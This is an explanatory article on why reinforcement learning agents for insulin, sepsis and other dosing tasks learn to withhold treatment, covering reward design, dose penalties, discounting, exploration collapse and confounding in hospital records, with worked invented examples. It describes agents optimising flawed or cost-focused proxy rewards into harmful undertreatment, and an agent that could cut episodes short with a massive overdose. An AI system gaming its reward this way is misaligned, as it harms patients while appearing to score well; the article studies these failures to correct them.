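# Do-nothing policies in medical reinforcement learning: causes, remedies and evidence

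## What is a do-nothing policy in medical control?

A do-nothing policy gives a patient little or no treatment, whatever the patient's condition. Programs trained by reinforcement learning can settle on such a policy. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent makes a sequence of decisions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to treatments that need repeated adjustment, such as insulin, blood-pressure drugs, mechanical ventilation and sedation. Most of the evidence about do-nothing policies comes from simulated patients and past hospital records.

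### An insulin controller that gives no insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which causes chronic complications, and too much drives it low (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death. A controller that gives almost no insulin will never cause hypoglycaemia by overdosing. It would therefore score very well on a measure that counts only low-glucose events, even though the patient's glucose would be high nearly all the time.

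Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, accidentally produced a do-nothing controller. They trained agents separately for each of 30 simulated patients. For one patient, adolescent#002, the agents reliably gave no insulin, and the patient's blood glucose was high (above 180 mg/dL) 97% of the time on average.

In this set-up, the *state* is the patient's condition at a given moment. The simulator tracks it with 13 numbers, but the agent receives only the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals, and no information about meals. The *action* is the insulin dose for the next five minutes. The *reward* is a score the agent receives after each action, here the negative of a risk score for the current glucose level. The risk score weighs low glucose more heavily than high glucose, so 70 and 280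 mg/dL count as equally bad. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Fox and colleagues set γ to 0.99. With five-minute steps, a glucose reading one hour ahead counts at about 89% of its full weight and a reading one day ahead at about 6%. The complications of high glucose take years to develop, so the agent can account for them only if the score for each reading already reflects them.

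An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. This definition accounts for the patient's health only through the reward. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

### Null actions in four clinical tasks

The null action is the choice to give no dose or make no intervention at a decision step. Its effect on the patient depends on the task and on which treatments continue without the agent.

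In insulin control, doing nothing means giving a dose of zero. Fox and colleagues deliberately made this choice easy. Their network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and every negative number means no insulin. When they removed the negative half of the range for one virtual child, the share of test runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL rose from 0% to 6.6%, so making zero easy to choose can improve safety. A patient may also still receive insulin when the agent gives none, because some agents control only part of the treatment. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), a standard calculator doses insulin for announced meals and the agent controls only the remainder, at 0 to 10 units an hour. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix the background insulin in advance, and their agent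 recommends extra doses and meals. An agent that did nothing in either system would undertreat its patient, but less severely than a do-nothing agent in sole charge of the pump.

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by infection. Its treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients and divided each of these two treatments into five levels, zero and four ranges of the doses physicians gave. This makes 25 combinations to choose from every four hours. The null action gives neither treatment, though the patient may still receive antibiotics and other care. Too little treatment can leave blood pressure too low to supply the organs. Too much fluid accumulates in the tissues and can itself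 cause organ dysfunction, and an agent rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets might do long-term harm with excessive vasopressors (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*).

Doing nothing is harder to define for mechanical ventilation. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the agent chooses six ventilator settings. These include the volume of each breath, from 3 to 12 ml per kilogram of body weight, the rate, from 5 to 60 breaths a minute, and the oxygen fraction, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. No combination switches the ventilator off, so the closest equivalent to a null action is to set everything to its minimum. This would be dangerous, because setting breath volume and oxygen both too low can cause severe hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages organs. Ventilation can also injure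 the lungs and, when prolonged, cause infection and weaken the diaphragm. Yousuf and colleagues also cite a U-shaped relation between blood oxygen and mortality, with more deaths at both low and high oxygen levels.

If the agent decides only whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube), the null action is again clearly not to intubate. Gottesman and colleagues trained such an agent on their sepsis records, and it made the opposite error to a do-nothing policy, recommending intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. This happened because intubation was the only treatment it could recommend for patients it identified as needing more care. The overuse disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

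In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026), an agent sets hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, and the null action is a zero dose of all four. Untreated pain can disrupt the heart and breathing and become chronic, and the paper cites an estimate that nearly 70% of patients have pain that staff miss or undertreat. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), under-sedation also causes anxiety and agitation, while over-sedation can lower blood pressure, slow recovery and delay the patient's release from the ventilator.

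The significance of a zero dose also depends on the length of the decision step. The simulated controller in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) revises the propofol dose every five seconds, so a single zero means very little. In the sepsis task, a zero leaves the patient without fluids or vasopressors for four hours.

### Training in a simulator and training on records

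An agent can learn these tasks in two ways. The first is to try doses on virtual patients in a simulator and observe what follows. Fox and colleagues used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Their agents needed about 16.5 years of simulated time per patient. Agents taken from before the 50th of 300 rounds of training let glucose fall catastrophically in more than 17% of test runs, so nobody could run this experiment on people.

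Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from recorded decisions and outcomes, without trying new actions on patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara, for example, used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) identifies the lack of exploration as the key difference from training in a simulator. If clinicians always treated a certain kind of patient, the records contain no evidence of what happens without treatment, so the algorithm has to extrapolate and may overestimate the return from doing nothing.

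When an agent in a simulator wrongly withholds insulin, glucose rises and the reward falls, so the agent can learn from the result. An offline agent that wrongly favours inaction gets no such correction. However, an agent trained in a simulator learns from equations that can differ from how real patients behave. For example, people with diabetes commonly eat something when their glucose drops, but Fox and colleagues' virtual patients do not, so low glucose is harder to recover from in the simulation than in life.

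### Which policies count

A do-nothing policy chooses the null action, or a negligible dose, in nearly every state, including states where the patient needs treatment. Choosing the null action often is not enough to meet this definition, because many patients need nothing at most moments. A single missed dose is not enough either, because it is an ordinary error.

A policy that always gives the same low dose fails differently. It ignores the patient's condition much as a do-nothing policy does, but its doses have real effects and can accumulate. In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) trained several agents on one virtual patient, with insulin doses from 0 to 5 units. The agent trained with a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, settled on 1 unit at every step. They say this was probably because giving no insulin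 led to penalties for high glucose, while larger doses led to penalties for low glucose and an additional penalty for the dose itself. The agent had no information about insulin still active from earlier doses, so it repeated the smallest dose above zero. It tended to overdose during training, with episodes ending in hypoglycaemia. Another agent, which was given an estimate of the residual insulin, also used only 1-unit doses but learned when to withhold them, and none of its test episodes ended in hypoglycaemia.

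Ending an episode early is also a separate problem from doing nothing. An episode is one training run, and it usually stops if the patient reaches some extreme state. Fox and colleagues' reward is always negative, so an agent could lose fewer points by quickly reaching a dangerous glucose level and ending the run, for example with a massive insulin overdose. They therefore subtracted 100,000 points from any run in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. An agent that exploits early endings cuts its runs short, whereas the agents for adolescent#002 gave no insulin through runs that lasted the full ten days.

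Justified restraint means withholding treatment in states where this is expected to help the patient. The insulin system in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* stops all insulin when it detects impending low blood glucose, which is plainly right. Other cases are harder to judge. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), a change to the reward led the learned policy to give less fluid to patients who were not in sepsis, which the paper calls possibly "a sensible change". The policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) rarely prescribes vasopressors, but the physicians in its records also rarely prescribed them, except to patients with very high organ failure scores. Counting zero doses is not enough to distinguish these policies from a do-nothing policy. That also requires knowing what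 the agent does when the patient deteriorates, and using clinical judgement to decide which states call for treatment.

A policy can also do nothing in only some states. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from their sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure, who had the greatest need. These policies may treat everyone else normally, so they do not meet the full definition.

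### Three causes

A policy can leave a patient untreated for very different reasons, and action values let us distinguish them precisely. Q\*(s, 0) is the true value of taking the null action in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the corresponding value of giving a nonzero dose a.

**The reward makes inaction optimal.** In this case Q\*(s, 0) is at least as large as Q\*(s, a) for every dose, in nearly every state. A perfect learning algorithm with unlimited data would still arrive at a do-nothing policy, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the reward. Penalties for acting push in this direction. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that supports people with type 1 diabetes in decisions about meals and insulin, has an action labelled NOTHING and a reward term that discourages repeated use of any other action. Basu and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the square of the dose, and Kwon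 and colleagues penalize frequent interventions. Each of these penalties has a clinical reason, and none makes inaction optimal by itself. Basu and colleagues' penalty is 2.5 points at the maximum dose, compared with a reward of 10 points for each step in the target range. Inaction becomes optimal when such penalties, or heavier penalties for the harms of treatment than for the harms of neglect, outweigh the reward that treatment can bring.

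**Training settles on inaction even though it is not optimal.** Some dose has a higher true value than zero, but the agent either never learns this or loses the ability to act on it. Adolescent#002 is probably an example. Fox and colleagues report that the agent's exploration, its random variation of doses, fell to zero soon after it learned to give no insulin. When they started instead from an agent already trained on another virtual patient, time in hyperglycaemia fell from 97% to 39.2%. This is good evidence that a better policy was achievable. It does not show that the starting point alone caused the improvement, because they also changed the second agent's reward by removing the penalty for extreme glucose and adding 100 points to every step.

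Work outside drug dosing describes related failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), which covers agents that gather evidence before committing to a clinical decision, notes that training has no success to reinforce if the initial policy never produces the desired behaviour. In the non-medical experiments of *Zero Collapse* (2026), some agents improved substantially before falling into a lasting state of near-zero reward. Near-zero reward is different from a null action, so this result supports the general mechanism but is not evidence about dosing.

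**The data make inaction look better than it is.** Here the agent relies on an estimate of Q\*(s, 0) that is too high, or on estimates for treatment that are too low. Gottesman and colleagues attribute their minimal-treatment result to this kind of error. The sickest patients received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway because they were so ill. The records had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm gave rarely or never tried actions a higher estimated value than treatments with known poor outcomes. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) similarly warns that existing offline methods may learn to recommend "insufficiently intensive treatments".

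The causes can occur together, and they need different remedies. A better reward will not make up for missing records of untreated patients. If the reward favours withholding needed treatment, more exploration will only help the agent learn to do so faster.

### How common is the failure?

Nobody appears to have measured how often medical agents learn to do nothing. The closest figure comes from Fox and colleagues, who reported it for one virtual patient in 30, with one algorithm and one reward in one simulator. Other agents trained in simulators have learned to treat their patients. In *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator for Alzheimer's medication, the trained agents significantly outperformed a policy of no medication over 1,000 simulated patients, and also outperformed a policy that imitated clinicians. Basu and colleagues' agents all gave insulin. The literature therefore does not yet support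 the claim that medical agents "often" learn to do nothing. However, the published cases could understate the problem, since a researcher whose agent stops treating may well fix the reward and report only the version that works.

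## Why do agents trained in simulators stop treating?

An agent in a simulator loses reward when it wrongly withholds a drug, but it can end up never giving the drug at all. Either the reward makes inaction optimal, or the agent stops dosing before it has learned to dose well. A slow-acting drug can make both more likely.

### When is a dose worth its cost?

Take an invented example in which a patient's glucose is high. Leaving it untreated costs the agent 10 points. A dose costs 2 points and removes the high-glucose cost, but it also has a 10% chance of causing low glucose, which costs H points. Without discounting, the expected costs are:

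- No dose: 10
- Dose: 2 + 0.1 × H

Dosing is better than withholding only if H is below 80. At H = 50, a dose loses 7 points on average, 3 fewer than withholding. At H = 90 it loses 11, and even a perfect learner would withhold it. If the patient were nearly always in this situation, the optimal policy would be a do-nothing policy. That policy is justified if a low really is nine times as harmful as a high, but if the designer raised H only as a precaution, it wrongly leaves the patient untreated.

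Now suppose that H is 50 and that insulin takes 12 steps to act, which is an hour at five minutes a step. The agent still pays 2 points for the dose immediately, but the benefit and the possible low both arrive an hour later. Together they are worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, which the agent multiplies by γ¹²:

- At γ = 0.99, the delayed gain is worth 4.43 points now. This is more than 2, so the agent doses.
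- At γ = 0.9, it is worth 1.41 points. This is less than 2, so the agent does not.

The patient and the drug are the same in both cases. The agent's choice flips at a discount factor of about 0.926.

Discounting matters here only because the penalty for dosing comes before any other reward or penalty. Without that penalty, the agent would compare 10 points with 0.1 × H, both discounted by the same factor, and would dose whenever H was below 100. If the low came much later than the benefit, heavy discounting would encourage dosing because the agent would give the low little weight, so a short-sighted agent can overtreat as well as undertreat.

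The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of the step. The 0.99 per five minutes that Fox and colleagues used is about 0.89 per hour, while the example's 0.9 per five minutes is only 0.28 per hour. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used 0.67 per hour for an agent that learned insulin dosing from hospital records. The usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), gives this agent a horizon of about three hours. The team chose a low value because glucose changes quickly, and they worried that an agent with a longer horizon would give too much weight to distant rewards that the current state does not affect. At 0.67 per hour, the delayed gain in the example would be worth 3.35 points after one hour, enough to justify the dose, but only 1.50 after three hours. A discount factor that suits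 a fast-acting drug could therefore make an agent withhold a slower one.

### How the Magni risk function weighs lows and highs

In a real glucose task the designer has to choose a cost for every glucose level, and the choice usually reflects the fact that lows are more immediately dangerous than highs. The risk score in Fox and colleagues' reward comes from a function that Magni and colleagues published in 2007. For a glucose level b in mg/dL it is

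risk(b) = 10 × [c₀ × ((ln b)^c₁ − c₂)]²

where c₀ = 3.35506, c₁ = 0.8353 and c₂ = 3.7932. Rounded to whole numbers, the formula gives these values:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 40 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 75 | 50 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 22 | 27 | 50 |

The logarithm produces the asymmetry by stretching the scale at low glucose and compressing it at high glucose. A fall of 69 mg/dL from the best level, 139 mg/dL, is therefore as bad as a rise of 141 mg/dL.

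The formula that Fox and colleagues print appears to have a misplaced bracket, so the one above differs from it. Their version multiplies only the logarithm by c₀ and then subtracts c₂. As printed, it gives scores of about 550 at 70 mg/dL and 1,090 at 280, and puts the lowest risk at about 3 mg/dL, a level they would class as a catastrophic failure. They also state that 70 and 280 have the same score, 25. Moving the bracket makes the two scores equal, but at about 22 rather than 25. This correction is based on the constants and the stated match, not on the 2007 paper itself.

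This asymmetry is unlikely, on its own, to explain an agent that gives no insulin at all. Suppose a dose usually brings glucose to 139 but sometimes overshoots to 40, and each result lasts equally long. If glucose is 180, the dose can lower the Magni risk by only 3 points, so it is worth giving only if the chance of overshooting is below about 4%. If glucose is 300, the dose can lower the risk by 27 points and is worth giving if that chance is below about 36%. The Magni function makes an agent cautious about treating mildly raised glucose but still gives it a strong reason to treat very high glucose.

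Fox and colleagues' results across their 30 virtual patients fit this reading. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 0.73% with their agents and 1.98% with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that many commercial insulin systems use. The median share above 180 mg/dL was slightly higher with the agents, at 26.2% compared with 24.7%. The comparison was fair because the PID controller had been tuned to minimise the same risk score. The agents scored better because they produced fewer lows, despite a few more highs. Fox and colleagues wanted this trade-off. They had also tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target level, but kept the Magni function because it led to less hypoglycaemia.

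### Penalties for the dose itself

Some designers also penalize the agent for each dose. In the example, the 2-point penalty lowers the largest acceptable H from 100 to 80. The penalty applies even when the dose does no harm, and there is no matching penalty for withholding a dose.

Basu and colleagues deduct 0.1a² from the reward for a dose of a units. The rest of the reward treats highs and lows alike, deducting 1 point when glucose is above 150 or below 100 and moving the wrong way, and 100 points when it leaves the range from 70 to 200, which also ends the episode. The dose penalty is therefore the only part that directly favours doing less. They included it to prevent overdosing, and because patients can develop resistance to a drug and stop responding to small doses. Glucose readings do not capture the harm of resistance. But where the aim is only to prevent lows, a dose penalty counts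 the same danger twice, since the agent already loses points if a low occurs.

The shape of the charge matters as much as its size. Suppose each unit of insulin is worth v points to the patient and the charge is k × a². The net value of a dose is

v × a − k × a²

which is highest at a = v/(2k). This is always above zero if the insulin has any benefit at all. A squared charge therefore shrinks doses without eliminating them. With v = 1 and k = 0.1, the best dose is 5 units and its net value is 2.5 points. If the designer adds a fixed charge of 3 points for giving any dose, the best choice becomes zero. Fixed charges, like the 2 points in the example, are thus more likely to produce null actions than squared ones. A squared charge can also favour zero if the agent can choose only from a short list of doses and the smallest one is already large.

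Squaring the dose penalty also favors spreading insulin over several smaller doses. Under Basu and colleagues' formula, one dose of 5 units loses 2.5 points, while five doses of 1 unit lose 0.5 in total. Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same reward and the same virtual adult, and both of the agents they compared settled on giving mostly the lowest dose. They attribute this partly to the dose penalty and partly to the agents' information about insulin still active in the body. They did not train an agent without the penalty, so its share of the effect is unknown. It was probably small, because going from 1 unit to 2 adds only 0.3 points to the penalty, compared with a gain of 10 for a step in the target range and a loss of 100 if blood glucose falls low enough to end the episode.

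Desman and colleagues used a much smaller dose penalty, 0.001a². They capped doses at 10 units an hour, so the penalty never exceeds 0.1 points, while their glucose reward runs from −1 to +0.2. Their glucose reward could also discourage treatment, because every level from 220 mg/dL upwards scores −1 and the agent gains nothing immediately by bringing a patient from 400 down to 300. With a three-hour horizon, a dose that could not bring glucose below 220 in time would incur the penalty without improving the glucose score.

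Nevertheless, their agent did not stop treating. On the recorded patients, it recommended less insulin than clinicians gave when glucose was below 180, and more when glucose was above 200. In the 10% of cases where it disagreed most with clinicians, average glucose was about 142 in the internal test set, and the clinicians gave 5.9 units where the agent recommended 1.8. The agent therefore appears to recommend lower doses near the bottom of the target range (140 to 180). Because these are recommendations on past records, they do not show what would have happened to the patients, but they do show that a reward can include a dose penalty without producing a do-nothing policy.

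### A reward that counts the price of insulin

A dose charge becomes more dangerous when it stands for something other than the patient's health. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained an agent in a version of Fox and colleagues' simulator with a reward that gave priority to reducing the monetary cost of insulin. They then scored the result on a standard measure of health risk, which they treated as the true objective. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

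| How the policy was obtained | Median health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Training on the health measure itself | −43.4 |
| Imitating a PID controller | −72.6 |
| Training on the cost-focused reward | −599.0 |

The agent trained on the cost-focused reward did about eight times worse than the policy that copied an ordinary controller. The result varied little across five training runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that this reward correlated positively with the health measure in the situations that the imitation policy encountered. The correlation broke down once an agent optimised the reward, because the agent reached glucose levels that the imitation policy rarely or never produced. A designer who checked the reward only against data from a competent controller could easily have concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for health.

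The change in dosing can also be small. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the imitation policy at any one moment, yet produces glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The agent makes a decision every few minutes and the shortfalls add up, so someone who compared the two policies dose by dose could miss the harm. Because the agent still gives insulin, this is undertreatment rather than a do-nothing policy.

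Their attempts to correct the problem support this explanation. One common method penalises the agent for choosing different actions from a trusted policy. With that method the best health scores were −73.4 and −74.8, no better than the imitation policy. Their own method instead penalises the agent for reaching different situations. It maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J(π, R̃) is the policy's return under the flawed reward, μ records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, and χ² measures how far the agent's visits differ from those of the trusted policy. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. This raised the score to −47.6, close to what training on the health measure achieved. All of these results come from a simulator, and the method needs a trusted policy that already treats patients reasonably well.

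### Drugs that act slowly and for a long time

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. Drugs break this assumption if the state does not include the doses already given. In Basu and colleagues' formal description, the next state depends on the current glucose level and on every dose from the past κ steps, where κ is the number of steps a dose takes to wear off.

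Suppose a patient's glucose is 160 mg/dL on two occasions. On the first, the patient has had no recent insulin and needs some. On the second, the patient has just had several doses, and another would make glucose too low. An agent that receives only the glucose reading gets the same input both times, so it learns one value for each dose, averaged over the two situations. It may then choose a compromise dose that is wrong for both.

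This probably explains why Basu and colleagues' standard agent settled on the constant 1-unit dose described in the previous section. Hand-written rules can have the same problem. The team tested one that gave 5 units when glucose was between 190 and 200 mg/dL, one unit less for each 10 mg/dL below that, and nothing at 150. All ten of its test episodes ended in hypoglycaemia because insulin from the earlier, larger doses was still acting.

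Their solution is to give the agent a running estimate of active insulin:

eₜ = λ × eₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the active amount at step t, aₜ₋₁ is the previous dose, and λ (unrelated to the weight in the previous formula) is the fraction that remains active from one step to the next. Wang and Gu set λ to 0.95, so a constant minimum dose can add up to a large treatment. A single unit decays to 0.54 units after 12 steps, but a unit given at every step builds up to about 9 units in that time and eventually approaches 20.

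The agent with this estimate took more null actions than the standard agent and controlled glucose better as a result. Basu and colleagues also compared it with an agent that received its last 15 doses and had to learn how to use them. That agent earned a similar total reward, but it used every dose from 0 to 5 units and often overdosed after meals, which ended episodes in hypoglycaemia. The agent with the running estimate avoided this but spent slightly more time with high glucose.

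None of these agents settled on zero, so the experiment does not show that hidden drug effects cause do-nothing policies, but it does suggest how they could. The standard agent chose the smallest dose above zero, and Basu and colleagues suspect that even 2 units might have pushed the more careful agent into hypoglycaemia. If the smallest nonzero dose had been larger, the best constant choice might well have been no insulin. The set-up also discouraged inaction unusually strongly, because episodes began with glucose between 150 and 195 and ended, with the 100-point loss, as soon as it passed 200. Fox and colleagues' episodes continued up to 1,000 mg/dL, which left far more room for an agent to give no insulin for days. Basu and colleagues used one virtual patient and removed the noise from the glucose sensor, so other patients could produce different results.

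Drugs that act slowly also make the agent learn more slowly. A standard Q-learning update sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a dose takes 12 steps to act, its benefit must propagate back through 12 such updates to reach the decision to dose, while the penalty for dosing is included immediately. Early in training, the estimated value of a dose can therefore include the penalty but none of the benefit, which makes the null action look better by exactly the size of the penalty.

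Wang and Gu addressed this with multi-step learning, which adds up the rewards observed over several steps (16 in their case) before relying on an estimate. They also made the agent train more often on the experiences it had predicted worst. With both changes, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than Basu and colleagues' agent, though changing how experiences were chosen did not improve the final result by itself. The new agent also responded faster when glucose rose. It kept glucose in its target range for 85.6% of the test time, which they report as 28.7% higher than the comparison agent.

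An agent can have a high percentage of time in range while failing to treat the meals that matter most, because nearly all of the test episodes ended when glucose rose above 200 after a meal, and the percentage excludes any time after an episode ends. The test also covered only ten episodes on one virtual patient, with one of the five trained versions of each agent.

### How early mistakes can stop an agent from exploring

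An untrained agent has to try doses more or less at random, and random doses of insulin are dangerous. Fox and colleagues capped the dose for each five-minute step at roughly what the patient would normally need for a meal. The negative half of the network's output range means no insulin, so an agent that picked outputs uniformly at random would give insulin half of the time and average a quarter of the maximum dose per step, or about three meals' worth of insulin every hour. Fox and colleagues had first considered an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of doses, but found it impractical to build a list that covered a whole day's needs and was also safe to explore.

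The invented example shows how such a start can lead to a do-nothing policy. With H = 50, a dose is worth giving only if the chance of a low is below 16%. A competent agent faces a 10% chance, so it should dose. An agent that is still learning follows each dose with more badly timed ones, so its chance of a low might be 20%. Dosing then loses 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12 points, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

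So the agent learns to dose less, which is correct given how badly it currently doses. The value of a dose is low if the agent follows its current policy afterwards, even though Q\*(s, a), the value if it acted optimally afterwards, is high. As the agent doses less, it gathers fewer examples of well-timed doses, which it needs to bring the risk down to 10%. Eventually it may stop dosing altogether. Training methods that raise the penalty for lows after each violation can speed this up, which is a problem for the constrained methods discussed later.

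The virtual patient adolescent#002 is the best evidence that this happens. The agent's exploration fell to zero soon after it learned to give no insulin. Fox and colleagues trained on each patient three times and describe the poor result for this one as reliable, so a single unlucky run does not explain it. They used a large penalty for extreme glucose, which random overdoses could trigger and which giving no insulin avoided. This sequence of events fits the account above, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause. The account also does not explain why the same thing did not happen with the other 29 virtual patients.

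Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, should in principle resist this collapse, because it rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. At each step it adds a bonus, α × H(π), to the reward, where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are (not the penalty for a low), and α is a weight that the algorithm adjusts automatically. But the bonus applies to the network's output, not to the insulin the patient receives, and every negative output means no insulin. An agent can therefore earn the bonus by varying its output within the negative half of the range, while almost never giving a dose. If the output before the final squashing step has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent gives insulin about 3 times in 100,000 steps. Because all negative outputs have the same effect on the patient, the agent also can't learn from the rewards which way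 to move its output. Fox and colleagues did not test whether this feature contributed to the failure, but they found that it made dosing safer for another patient, so removing it would also have a drawback.

The agent also stores its last million steps, about nine and a half years of simulated time, and continues to learn from them. Doses from early in training therefore remain in the store for a while, but they were mostly random, so the store may contain many overdoses and few examples of good treatment.

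Choosing the best version of an agent after training does not necessarily prevent a do-nothing policy. Fox and colleagues discarded any version that let glucose fall below 30 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL in a validation run, then took the one with the lowest average risk. This reduced the share of test runs that ended in a catastrophic low from nearly half, using the final version, to 0.07%. But an agent that gives no insulin can pass the same check, as long as glucose stays below 1,000. The procedure then selects a version that treats the patient only if training has produced one that passes the check and has a lower average risk. Training apparently produced no such version for adolescent#002.

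An agent can also lack experience of one kind of treatment while treating normally otherwise. Wang and Gu's agents rarely gave enough insulin for large meals. These meals pushed glucose above 200, which ended the episode, so the agents collected few examples of what happens afterwards and had little chance to learn a better response. Wang and Gu also suggest a simpler explanation, that the maximum dose of 5 units may have been too small to prevent the rise. If so, the agents needed larger doses to choose from, and more exploration would not have helped.

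## Why do agents trained on hospital records recommend no treatment?

Agents trained on hospital records can learn to withhold treatment from the patients who need it most. The sickest patients in those records received the most treatment and died most often, so an algorithm can wrongly estimate that treatment raises the risk of death.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

The best-known example is the sepsis result from Gottesman and colleagues, described earlier. Their patients came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and they summarised each patient with 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The reward was zero until the final four-hour interval, when it was positive if the patient survived and negative if they died.

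Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. They say this makes little clinical sense but is understandable given the data, which showed poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and included no outcomes for equally sick patients left untreated. They do not report how many patients this affected.

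The reward made the problem harder because it came only at the end of a stay. An average stay lasted 13 intervals, so the agent had to judge 13 decisions from one outcome.

Training on records can also produce too much treatment, as it did with their intubation-only agent.

### How confounding makes treatment look harmful

Take an invented example with 100 severe and 100 mild patients. Treatment cuts mortality from 60% to 40% in the severe patients and from 10% to 5% in the mild ones, so it helps both groups. Doctors treat 90 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones. The expected deaths are:

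| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| Mild | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 36.5 | 100 | 15 |

Suppose the agent's description of a patient leaves out severity, so all 200 patients share one recorded state. The agent then has only the bottom row to learn from, where mortality is 36.5% with treatment and 15% without. If the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, treatment has an estimated value of 0.27 and no treatment has 0.70. The agent therefore recommends no treatment for anyone.

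From these figures, the agent would predict 30 deaths among the 200 patients under its policy, but 70 would die, compared with 51.5 under the doctors' decisions and 45 if everyone were treated. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the wrong percentages more precise.

One cause is confounding by severity. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found it in sepsis records, as they report in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. When they grouped patients of different severity into one state, the algorithm favoured the lower level of treatment for all of them. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar example with "healthy" and "sick" patients, in which the same confounding gives a high evaluation score to a policy that never treats.

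### Can a better description of the patient fix this?

If the state includes severity, the agent in the example compares 40% with 60% for severe patients and 5% with 10% for mild ones, and recommends treatment for both. But the information has to be very accurate. Suppose a recorded measurement classifies 80% of each group correctly, and doctors still treat according to true severity. Mortality in the two recorded states would then be:

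| Accuracy | Recorded state | Mortality if treated | Mortality if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Looks severe | 39% | 25% |
| 80% | Looks mild | 29% | 11% |
| 95% | Looks severe | 40% | 44% |
| 95% | Looks mild | 16% | 10% |

At 80% accuracy, the agent would still withhold treatment from everyone. At 95%, it would treat patients who look severe but not those who look mild, because many of the few treated patients who look mild are severe cases that were misclassified. A partial improvement in accuracy can therefore leave the recommendation unchanged. The accuracy needed depends on how much treatment helps and how closely doctors match it to severity.

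Liu and colleagues tried to build better states from 21,189 intensive-care stays. They used canonical correlation analysis to weight each measurement by how well it tracks treatment, clinical condition and death, then sorted patients into 200 groups using the weighted measurements. They also included the treatment each patient had received in the past 12 hours, so that the agent could account for earlier doses.

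In the 15 new states where septic shock was most common, clinicians gave patients with and without shock much more similar vasopressor doses than in states built without the weighting. This suggests that the new states captured more of what clinicians were responding to. The resulting policy recommended the largest fluid volumes for septic shock more often than clinicians did, but the highest vasopressor doses less often. The paper compares the two sets of states but not the policies learned from them, so it does not show how much the new states reduced undertreatment.

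The way patients are grouped can greatly change the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. On average, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A grouping that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that the policy built on it is right.

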